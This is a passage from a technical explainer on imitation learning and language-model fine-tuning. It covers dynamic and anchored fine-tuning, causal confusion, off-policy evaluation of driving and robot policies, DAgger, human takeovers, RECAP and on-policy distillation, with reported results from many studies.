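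The evaluation sampled 16 answers per problem at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This probably favours dynamic fine-tuning, because its more concentrated probabilities lead to fewer random errors. A comparison that always took the most probable token at each step would show how much of the gain comes from that concentration.

Scaling by probability also helped when training on filtered answers. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Plain cloning of these answers scored 24.0, while dynamic fine-tuning scored 35.4. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that keeps generating new answers, scored 32.0.

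### Where the method fails

A model may assign a token low probability because the token is a mistake or because the model has not yet learned it. Wu and colleagues found that on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested an equivalent objective more widely in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. The table's second column gives the average probability of the recorded tokens before training.

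| Task and model | Initial probability | Ordinary fine-tuning | Probability objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

The mathematics result closely replicates the original. The puzzle result is what one would expect, since a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes about a hundredth of its usual gradient. Anyone with a log can measure the average probability the model assigns to its tokens before choosing an objective, though a model can also be confident and wrong.

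A simpler rule works about as well in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2 when trained with ordinary log loss that ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out unlikely tokens rather than from the exact form of the weight. A controlled test in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is consistent with this. Dynamic fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the data were too difficult for their quantity, but it had limited ability to fit highly complex data.

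### Anchored fine-tuning

In dynamic fine-tuning, tokens that become more likely get more weight, which makes them even more likely, so training can gradually come to depend on less of the log. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) counters this drift by adding a penalty λ KL(π_base‖π). The divergence is large when the new model gives very little probability to text the base model often generates.

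With 10,000 medical examples and LLaMA-2-7B, dynamic fine-tuning lowered the average score from 31.4 to 29.2, while the anchored version raised it to 42.0. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 33.4 without a penalty and 31.0 with the same kind of penalty. In mathematics with 10,000 examples, the anchor raised the score of dynamic fine-tuning by only about one point, from 27.8 to 28.8. The anchor apparently helps most where the probability weights alone lower the score.

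*GFT* (2026) later retested anchored fine-tuning, which raised all six reported scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lowered two of the six for DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct.

In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) compared the objectives on an agent that deletes unneeded files without harming protected ones. In each round, they trained the agent on its recent successes and a fixed set of 500 examples, then let it collect more. After six rounds, the average success rates over three runs were 3.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, 3.0% with an anchor alone, 22.2% for dynamic fine-tuning and 61.5% for dynamic fine-tuning with an anchor.

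Poor data cannot fully explain the failure of dynamic fine-tuning. Agents trained with dynamic fine-tuning on a set of logged successes reached 22.2%. When Ng and Dodgson applied anchored training to the same successes, the new agents reached 66.8%. The experiment covers one task and one base model, but it shows that training only on verified successes can still produce a poor policy.

### Separating mistakes from lessons

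A simpler remedy for drift is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, as *PriFT* (2026) does. This prevents the weights from reinforcing themselves, but they still measure only how familiar a token is to that model.

In *What Should SFT Learn?*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much the question helps predict each recorded token. They compute the token's probability under the frozen model with and without the question, keeping the preceding part of the answer in both cases. The score c is the fraction of the token's negative log-probability that the question removes, limited to between 0 and 1. In "12 × 15 = 180", the question makes "180" much easier to predict, so c is high. The question does little to help predict a connecting word such as "therefore".

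They then treat c as the reward for the recorded token and maximise reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the current model. The solution is again an exponentially tilted policy, and one step towards it has the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning with the token weight

w = p(e^(c/λ) − 1) / [1 + p(e^(c/λ) − 1)].

With p = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the weight is 0.39 for a token with c = 1 and 0.02 for one with c = 0.1. Dynamic fine-tuning would give both tokens a weight of 0.1. Gu and colleagues report consistent gains over ordinary and adaptive fine-tuning in mathematics and programming. However, c is informative only if the frozen model understands the question. If a fact is entirely new to the model, the question won't make the right token more likely, and the weight will be close to zero even though the log contains information the model lacks.

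### Signs of failure

Lost diversity is easy to miss in an average score, because a model that always uses one method can score well until a problem needs another. To check for it, one can sample 16 answers per question before and after training, then count the distinct methods and the questions with at least one correct answer. If average accuracy rises while the number of questions with a correct answer falls, training has mainly improved accuracy on questions the model could already solve sometimes.

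Memorisation is a particular risk with text because long passages almost never repeat, so a large model can fit each recorded answer separately, whatever weight that answer has. A simple test is to change the numbers in a training question. If the model still writes the recorded working, it has memorised the answer instead of learning the method.

A low loss on held-out tokens does not guarantee good long answers, because each prediction starts from correct recorded text. Dynamic fine-tuning makes this loss even harder to interpret, since by design it leaves some recorded tokens improbable. Accuracy on complete answers of different lengths is more informative. If accuracy falls steeply with length while the token loss is low, the model is probably failing to recover from its own mistakes, a problem that on-policy distillation addresses.

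Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at a task it already did well. In *How2Everything* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on recorded how-to instructions lowered the score of an instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B from 30.2 to 22.1 and shortened its answers from 102 tokens to 74. The same training slightly raised the base model's score, from 24.9 to 26.1. The drop probably occurred because the log has one reference answer per task, while the test accepts any procedure without a critical error. Reweighting the tokens of that answer would not add the other valid procedures to the log.

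## Testing a policy before it is deployed

Comparing values of β requires an estimate of each policy's return. Held-out loss is unsuitable because plain cloning is designed to minimise it. At the edge of the road, for example, a policy that steers back 90% of the time drives better than a plain clone but has a higher loss. Weighting the held-out loss would give each β its own weights, putting the losses on different scales.

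The worse of two driving policies can have the lower held-out loss, even when both were trained by plain behavioural cloning. Held-out loss measures errors in the states that the old drivers reached, but Park and colleagues found that errors in the states the new policy reaches predict performance best.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns when to brake from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. Its predictions are accurate on recorded drives, but on the road it doesn't brake, because the light stays off until it does.

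A network that takes its past actions as input can learn to just repeat the last one. Suppose a driver switches between throttle and brake on 4 of 100 decisions. A network that always repeats the previous action is right 96% of the time on held-out drives, but once it controls the car it never switches, so it never sets off from a standstill.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by training networks with and without the previous action as an input in several standard tasks. In three Atari games, they displayed that action as a symbol in a corner of the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never played as well. In Pong, they had a lower held-out loss than the others but earned less reward.

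The same paper cites another group's experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network given the car's past positions had a better held-out score than one without them (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

History can help a policy as well as harm it, and memory did help the robot arms of Mandlekar and colleagues, but held-out loss cannot show which is happening. A more direct test is to change the previous action in the network's input and keep the image the same. If the output follows the changed action even where the road requires a different one, the network is copying the previous action. Weighting good actions more heavily will not fix this, because careful drivers also repeat their last action most of the time.

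De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by querying the expert or running the policy, neither of which is possible with only a log. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether to call the problem causal confusion or distribution shift, and that the only general remedy so far is to query the expert online.

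### Low loss and poor results on robots

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then compared 82 saved versions over 930 runs on a real arm. The kind with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never moved. The demonstrations began with a pause, during which holding still was the correct prediction, and none of the held-out demonstrations included an arm that never starts. Cutting the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, even though the held-out error got slightly worse.

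Held-out error was a better guide to success in the runs where the arm moved. For one of the policies, its rank correlation with success in those runs was −0.81, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Within each kind of policy, though, held-out error predicted overall success no better than the number of training demonstrations did. These results come from one task on one arm, tested in dimmer light than was used for the demonstrations.

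Action error is a better guide than the training loss on held-out data to when to stop training, but it is a poor guide to success. For diffusion and flow policies, Cowling's held-out loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the policies' actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training a tenth of the way through. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports a similar result for a chess-playing robot. With 100 demonstrations, the loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the policy never succeeded, and had more than doubled by the time the success rate reached 10%. At one point in training, policies trained on five different amounts of chess data all had action errors of 22 to 24 mm, but their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

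An average error also doesn't show at which steps the errors occur. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, added noise to a policy that puts a lid on a box, either a little at every step or more of it only while the robot aligned the lid. The average error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points with noise at every step and by 40 with noise only during alignment.

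An alternative metric gives each prediction a score between 0 and 1. A prediction scores 1 if it is at least as close to the demonstrated action as the actions of successful demonstrations in similar states are to one another. The metric is the running product of these scores, averaged over the recording. If every other score is 1, a score of 0.2 at step 10 of 100 gives an average of 0.27, while the same score at step 90 gives 0.91. Early mistakes count more because they make the rest of the recording less relevant. On eight simulated tasks, the metric's rank correlation with success was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the training loss and −0.22 for squared action error. It needs tuning for each task to work this well, and it ranks policies without estimating their returns.

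### Importance-weighted returns

The oldest estimator reweights the returns of held-out drives. Let Gᵢ be the return of drive i and wᵢ the product of π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over its steps. The ordinary and normalised estimates are

V_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ and V_norm = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Suppose ten held-out drives reach the edge of the road, and we want to estimate the return of a policy that steers back 90% of the time. By chance, eight drivers steered back instead of the expected seven. Steering back returned exactly 50, and the other action returned exactly 30. The ordinary estimate is 53.4, which is higher than any return in the log. The normalised estimate is 48.8, close to the true 48. Normalising introduces a small bias but keeps the estimate within the range of logged returns. It doesn't solve the problem of the long products of ratios that whole drives require.

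Both versions need the drivers' action probabilities, which weighted cloning was designed not to need. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates them with a plain clone. If the clone gives an action a probability of 1% when the true probability is 2%, the weight is twice what it should be. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Si, Stephens and Moodie, 2025), a study of medical treatment rules, identifies estimated probabilities near zero as the main source of instability.

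Pooling logs from drivers with different habits adds another error. Suppose half the drivers choose an action 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so a clone without memory gives two such choices in a row a probability of 0.25. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, because the first choice is evidence of who is driving. Since the drive's weight is divided by the clone's probability, it is 64% too high after only two steps. The clone used for evaluation therefore needs memory of earlier steps, even if the policy being tested has none.

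Averaging the logged returns with the training weights exp(βÂ), instead of using these probabilities, can overestimate a policy's return. In the example of the car behind the lorry, with weights computed from single returns, the estimate is 89 for a policy whose true return is about 15, because lucky overtakes have high returns and also get large weights. Evaluation has to use drives that were not used to train the policy or its critic.

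If the policy puts 30% of its probability on actions that nobody took, the ordinary estimate counts that 30% as zero return, and the normalised estimate ignores it. The problem is worse for a steering policy that outputs one exact angle, because almost no logged angle matches it and so almost every weight is zero.

### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* trains a new critic by bootstrapping, as AWAC does, but keeps the policy π fixed. For every logged step, it moves Q(s,a) towards

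r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′),

and repeats until the values settle. The estimated return is the average of Σₐ π(a|s₀) Q(s₀,a) over the starting states. If a step earns 1 and leads to the edge of the road, where the two actions are worth 50 and 30, its target is 1 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 49 for the new policy and 45 for the drivers' mix. No behaviour probabilities appear.

The method assumes that the state contains everything relevant, that the network can represent the true values, and that the log covers the actions π would take. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested the last assumption by adding a random policy to a set of trained robot policies. The random policy never succeeded, but the critic's value estimate for it was about as high as for the trained ones, and on one group of tasks the correlation between estimated and true returns fell from 0.93 to 0.54. Training the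 critic on successful demonstrations alone also raised its error five- to tenfold, because the training data then contained almost no failures. A driving log is therefore more useful for evaluation if it includes reckless drivers.

Choosing the critic's settings by held-out temporal-difference error, the squared gap between Q(s,a) and its target, fails. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that this error penalises a correct critic for randomness in the outcome. Suppose a turn leads with equal chance to a clear road worth 100 or a blocked road worth 0. A correct critic values the turn at 50 and the roads at 100 and 0, so its average squared error is 2,500 at the turn and 0 on the roads. A critic that also values the turn at 50 but wrongly values the roads at 75 and 25 has an average squared error of 625 at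 each step. Its total is 1,250, half that of the correct critic, so the wrong critic would be selected.

Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each candidate critic's unsquared error by the difference between its prediction and another candidate's, then average the products over the log. For a correct critic, the random part of the error averages out. They choose the candidate whose worst average is smallest, after subtracting a penalty that allows for differences between candidates.

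### The doubly robust combination

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the critic's estimate and uses importance weights to correct its errors:

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ wₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)] },

where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s,a) over the new policy's actions and wₜ is the product of ratios up to step t. Suppose the critic wrongly values holding straight at 40 instead of 30. Its estimate for the new policy is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. The 30% of entries that hold straight each show an error of −10 and have a weight of one third, so the correction is −1 and the result is 48.

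The estimate is guaranteed to approach the true return as data grow only if the critic or the action probabilities are right. The weights can still be extreme over long drives, and the log can't correct the critic's estimate for an action that nobody took. None of the three estimators detects hidden causes, so each would reproduce the error in the hospital drug example.

### How well the estimators rank policies

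The benchmark by Fu and colleagues supplies 10 to 96 policies per task, with each policy's true return measured over at least 1,000 runs. It scores estimators on error, rank correlation and *regret*, the return lost by trusting the estimator's top choices. In one half of the benchmark, the policies were trained on the same log that the estimator sees. The other half uses policies from elsewhere, which are more likely to differ greatly from the log. Weighted clones trained with different β resemble the policies in the first half, which is the easier one.

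Deng and colleagues chose fitted Q evaluation partly because value-based estimators were among the most accurate on that benchmark. They added a pretrained image network and a program that labels each run as a success or failure. On four groups of simulated tasks, the estimated returns were within 2% to 6% of the true ones and correlated with them at 0.88 to 0.96 across four policies. On a real arm, with 250 logged runs and labels that were right 83% of the time, the average error was 7.5%.

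These results are encouraging for a first sift, but the real policies had widely spaced success rates of 33%, 59% and 81%. Policies trained with neighbouring values of β will usually have much closer success rates, which makes them harder to rank. *Physical AI* reports a similar result with 15 real grasping policies, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. A score based on learned Q-values had a rank correlation of 0.94 with success, compared with 0.48 for temporal-difference error.

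A quicker method is to rank policies by the average value they get from the critic used to train them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) did this for policies that decide how long to hold buses at stops, and the ranking clearly separated the good settings from the bad ones. The method is less suitable for making a final choice, because if a policy has learned to follow the critic's errors, those same errors raise its score.

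### From the log to supervised trials

For a log of 1,000 drives, a reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. **Check the log.** Set aside whole drives, because neighbouring entries are almost copies of each other. Use 600 drives for training, 200 for choosing β and 200 for the final estimate. Look for long pauses and for inputs that reveal the last action.
2. **Check the weights.** Drop any β that fails the earlier checks for effective sample size and lucky outcomes.
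3. **Estimate the return with an interval.** Fit a critic for each policy on the training drives and apply the doubly robust correction on the held-out ones. Redraw the held-out drives with replacement several hundred times and take the middle 95% of the estimates. Do the same for the difference from the plain clone.
4. **Look for unfamiliar situations.** In held-out states, compare the policy's actions with logged actions in similar states. Show it the opening moments of each drive and check that it would set off, a test that Cowling proposes for robot arms.
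5. **Run a few candidates under supervision,** always including the plain clone.

The final 200 drives matter because the highest of several estimates is usually too high, whether the estimates are for policies or for untried actions. The interval in step 3 reflects random variation in which drives the log contains. It does not widen when a policy takes actions that are missing from the log, so a narrow interval is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate if the policy fails step 4.

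Replaying logged data cannot show which states the policy will reach or how other drivers will react to it. The trials can therefore include a check that measures the distance from each new state to the nearest logged one and returns control to the supervisor when that distance exceeds, say, the 99th percentile for held-out states. This distance is only a rough warning of failure. In Cowling's experiments, policies tended to fail more often when the ball's position was far from any training example, but the relation was weak among policies trained on the same amount of data.

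Detecting a small difference between policies takes many trial runs. After ten runs, the estimated success rate is still uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and reliably distinguishing a 70% success rate from 80% takes about 290 runs of each policy. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping when it looks good makes false positives more common, so the stopping rule has to account for the repeated checks.

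Wald's sequential test can decide between success rates of 60% and 80% by keeping a running total. Each success adds log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29, and each failure adds log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. The test accepts the policy when the total reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. Eleven successes in a row are enough to accept, and five failures in a row are enough to reject.

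When there are several candidate policies, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the next runs to the one with the highest plausible future performance and continues training it as the runs come in. This rule deliberately favours policies whose performance is uncertain, so it suits a robot arm in a padded enclosure, where failures do little damage, better than a car.

Safety needs a separate, stricter rule. A supervisor can end the trial at the first dangerous action, whatever the success rate so far. Even after 59 drives without a dangerous action, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5% of drives in the same conditions would contain one. Trials should therefore begin on quiet roads at low speed, and safe drives should be counted separately in each harder setting.

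## Collecting corrections when the log falls short

Suppose a supervised trial ends with the car stuck on the gravel shoulder, where no logged driver ever went. Someone then has to collect new data, and the most useful data come from the states that the policy itself reaches. More good driving is easy to record, but it would still leave out the gravel, because good drivers avoid it. Collecting data from the policy's own runs can take as little effort as labeling each run a success or failure, or as much as asking an expert what to do at every step.

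### DAgger

The standard method is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the states and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

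In step 2, the expert can also choose the action at some random time steps, less often with each round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the right steering for about 1,000 images per lap. Training the clone on more laps of the person's own driving did not reduce its falls, because those laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of DAgger and never fell after 15.

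In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well back. The policy trained to imitate it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, and more demonstrations did not help because the planner was never in that position. DAgger added these stuck positions to the training data, labeled with the action the planner would take, so later policies learned to get free. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input. Character accuracy was 85.5% with DAgger and 83.6% with ordinary training.

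### Why the guarantee depends on recovery

A log cannot show how often a clone errs in the states it reaches, but DAgger collects its labels in exactly those states. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the policies has a shortfall of at most

u × H × ε_N + a constant,

where u is again the cost of one mistake if the expert then takes over, and ε_N is the average error of the single policy that best fits the labels from all N rounds.

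With H = 100 and ε_N = 1%, the first term is 2 steps if u = 2 and 50 steps if u = 50. An expert label for a car on the gravel helps only if the car can get back to the road. If the car has gone over a cliff, even a perfect label is useless, and the policy has to get the decision before the fall right. DAgger also can't help much if no available policy fits the expert's labels, because ε_N then stays high.

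The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with u × H. The kart needed only 15 rounds for laps of 1,000 decisions, so the theorem seems to require more rounds than necessary.

### What the labels cost

Live labelling is hard for people because, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, the expert has to give controls quickly and without any effect on the car. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and eases off. When the policy is steering, the car doesn't respond to the driver, who may keep turning and record far too large an angle.

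Labelling the recording afterwards removes the time pressure but takes longer. The kart made five decisions a second, so a lap of 1,000 images lasted 200 seconds. At three seconds per image, labelling it would take 50 minutes. A still image also does not show how fast the kart is turning, and nobody finds out whether the labelled action would have saved it.

Collecting corrections can be dangerous, because the policy has to make mistakes before anyone can label the states that follow. Those mistakes are harmless in a computer game but can be fatal in a hospital.

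### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, which they call Easy, Goldilocks and Hard. To isolate compounding error, they assume unlimited data.

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit every state the learner reaches? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not necessarily | Demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
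| Hard | No | No | Answers from the expert |

In the Easy regime, enough data and a flexible enough model bring the error to zero, so there is no error to compound. With a finite log, however, a continuous controller can still drift.

In the Goldilocks regime, some error always remains, but the demonstrations contain examples of recovery. Let C be the largest factor by which the learner visits a state more often than the expert does. Plain cloning then loses at most the smaller of H × C × u × ε and H² × ε, where ε is its error rate on the expert's states. With H = 100, ε = 0.1%, u = 2 and C = 3, these are 0.6 and 10 steps, so the limit is 0.6 steps.

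A simulator can remove C from the bound without any new answers from the expert. One version of ALICE, a method from Spencer and colleagues, runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates how often it reaches each demonstrated state relative to the expert, reweights the demonstrations by that ratio, and retrains. The shortfall is then at most H × u × (ε + γ), where γ measures the error in the estimated ratios. Here ε is the error after reweighting, which can be larger than the original error if the model fits the more heavily weighted states poorly.

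The evidence for ALICE is theoretical. On seven standard control tasks, plain cloning from 25 expert runs nearly matched the expert, which left ALICE almost no room to improve. On the simulated walker, for example, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. Spencer and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including some by de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results from cloning by using better optimisation and different models. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show compounding error. They suspect that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime, but they do not test this.

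In the Hard regime, the policy reaches states that have no demonstrations to reweight, so the learner has to ask the expert what to do there. A simulator can sometimes provide the expert, as with Song and colleagues' controllers, which saw the simulator's exact state. Such a controller can label millions of states, but because it never needs to look around, it cannot teach the learner to gather information, for example by checking a mirror. In Song and colleagues' experiments, this approach became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as random motor noise increased.

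### Human takeovers

On a real robot, a person can watch the policy run and take control when it goes wrong. This is easier than labelling because the person sees how the robot responds to their actions. The recording also shows whether the recovery worked, and the person can step in before anything breaks.

Larchenko reduced the time it takes to collect corrections in the garment-folding competition. The program saved the state of the simulator whenever the predicted chance of success fell sharply. A person loaded the saved state, spent a few seconds fixing the garment by remote control, and returned control to the policy. If the policy finished the fold, the whole run became a demonstration. Still, Larchenko found corrections hard to make in simulation, and they helped little there.

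Takeovers also provide little information about how to do a task well when nothing has gone wrong. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note that takeovers interrupt the task, vary in quality even among expert operators, and cannot improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore use takeovers to correct large mistakes and the robot's own runs to improve the rest.

### RECAP

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a *vision-language-action model*. This is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

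1. Train a value network and a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks, then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the chosen task.
2. Run the robot. People label each run a success or a failure, and sometimes take over.
3. Retrain the value network on all the data for the task. Each step costs 1 point and failure costs a large penalty, so in runs that succeed, the value is minus the number of steps left.
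4. Estimate the advantage of every action. Label it "positive" if it exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise, but label all human corrections "positive".
5. Retrain the policy on everything, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the input is always "positive".

Steps 2 to 5 can be repeated. Both networks restart from their pretrained versions in each round, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift.

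At the edge of the road, steering back has an advantage of +6 and holding straight has an advantage of −14. With a threshold of zero, the policy learns to steer back when the input is "positive" and to hold straight when it is "negative". In theory, the "positive" policy is the same as one trained with keep-or-drop weights, but in practice the network also learns from the actions that a filter would discard.

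| Task | Time limit | New runs per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300, without takeovers | Over 90% success, 50% more successes per hour |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 alone and 360 with takeovers | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many successes per hour |
| Fold one shirt with the collar up | 200 seconds | 600, without takeovers | 97% success |

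RECAP also more than doubled successes per hour on making a double espresso and on folding varied laundry, which the researchers scored on a button-up shirt. That laundry task was the only one where success stayed below about 90%. In the collar test, the shirt started in a position where the earlier policy often failed, and 1,200 runs with a strict success label were enough to remove most of those failures.

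Amin and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression on the T-shirt task with the same robot data. The resulting policy had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than the policy that took advantage labels as input. This is evidence for using advantages as labels rather than as weights, but the weighted policy started from a pretrained model without the advantage input, which may explain part of the gap.

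RECAP explores little. It relies on randomness in the policy and on human takeovers to discover new actions, so it works best when the policy already succeeds sometimes.

### Hierarchical advantage weighting

When a person takes over from a robot partway through a task, it is hard to decide which actions deserve credit. Suppose the robot drops a bag, the person picks it up, and the robot finishes the task. If every action in the run counts as part of a success, training also reinforces the drop.

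Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, therefore apply the success label only to what the robot does after the last takeover. Their method, HABC, learns two values. *Viability* is the probability p of eventual success, and *efficiency* is minus the number of steps left, learned only from successful data. For each action, A_v is the change in the log-odds of success, and A_e is the change in efficiency minus the one step spent. The weight is

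g = 1 + tanh[(1 − p)A_v + pA_e].

If an action raises the chance of success from 20% to 40% and makes normal progress, its weight is 1.66. If success is already 95% likely and the robot pauses for a step, the weight is 0.26. The weight lies between 0 and 2, so no single lucky action can dominate. Actions from failed runs get a weight of 0, and demonstrations get 1. Takeovers also get 1 at first, but are later weighted by the formula.

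Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks for a two-armed robot, starting from 200 demonstrations each. Every round added 100 runs, and a person stepped in to finish about half of the failed ones. The table shows success rates over 50 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, three rounds | HABC, best version after more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a soft pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
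| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Put three items in a pouch and pull the drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

Much of this improvement could come from the new runs instead of the weights. A fairer comparison is with other methods given the same training budget, and HABC beat those on all three tasks after three rounds. One of those methods, which trained on equal parts demonstrations and takeovers, did worse on the two pouch tasks than training on demonstrations alone. Fang and colleagues attribute this to training too much on the unusual states where people step in. Another baseline kept only actions above an advantage threshold, but it left out RECAP's label input, so beating it does not show that HABC beats RECAP. The figures in the last column are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best version found.

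### On-policy distillation

For language models, another model can provide the corrections. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Like DAgger, the method gives feedback in states the student reaches, but the teacher only rates the student's tokens instead of supplying its own.

Let c_t be the question plus the student's answer up to token y_t. Training minimises the average, over answers the student writes, of

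Σₜ [log π_student(y_t|c_t) − log π_teacher(y_t|c_t)].

This is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, the reverse of the direction used in cloning. In practice, each token gets the score

r_t = log π_teacher(y_t|c_t) − log π_student(y_t|c_t),

and training multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by that score. The result resembles weighted cloning of the student's own text, except that weights can be negative.

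Suppose the student answers "What is 12 × 15?" with "12 × 10 + 12 × 6 = 192".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| 192 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The penalty falls on the 6, where the mistake happened. The final number is wrong, but it follows correctly from the preceding text, so it gets no penalty. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the same pattern in a real answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic, and the teacher's largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning.

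*DIAL-OPD* (2026) explains that scoring only the student's tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary at each position, greatly reduces data transfer. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 4,096-token answer needs 4,096 teacher scores instead of about 614 million. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the single-token score is correct on average, while the full distribution gives a denser training signal but uses more memory.

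### Cost compared with teacher text

The Qwen3 Technical Report compares two ways to improve a student language model already fine-tuned on teacher text. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Starting from the same student, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

Thinking Machines then compared on-policy distillation with training on more teacher text. Their student scored 60% after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts and reached 70% after distillation on about 77,000 more. Extrapolating from a trend, they estimate that fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation takes one-ninth of the compute if the teacher text already exists and about one-thirtieth if the teacher has to generate it. These savings are uncertain because Thinking Machines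 did not run the longer fine-tuning.

In a controlled comparison, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) varied who wrote the text separately from the direction of the KL divergence. For the same number of training steps, student-written text raised average accuracy by 1.8 points, and by 3.55 points when training used answers of up to 4,096 tokens. But student text has to be generated afresh, while teacher text and its scores can be stored and reused. With 128-token answers, stored teacher text reached 38–40% on MATH500 with substantially less computation.

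The two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues stored the teacher's full distribution for every token, which contains much more information than the text alone. They also started from a base model, whereas the student at Thinking Machines had already learned most of what it could easily learn from teacher text.

Zhao and colleagues found that training with reverse KL gave higher accuracy at first but made the student's answers less varied, which can hurt later reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the accuracy of a student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning, while that of a student trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%.

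On-policy distillation also cannot score an answer that the student never writes, so a student that lacks the necessary facts needs to train on the teacher's text first. The teacher's errors matter too, although Sriraman and colleagues show that querying an unreliable expert online can take far less data than cloning its runs.

### Matching the data to the failure

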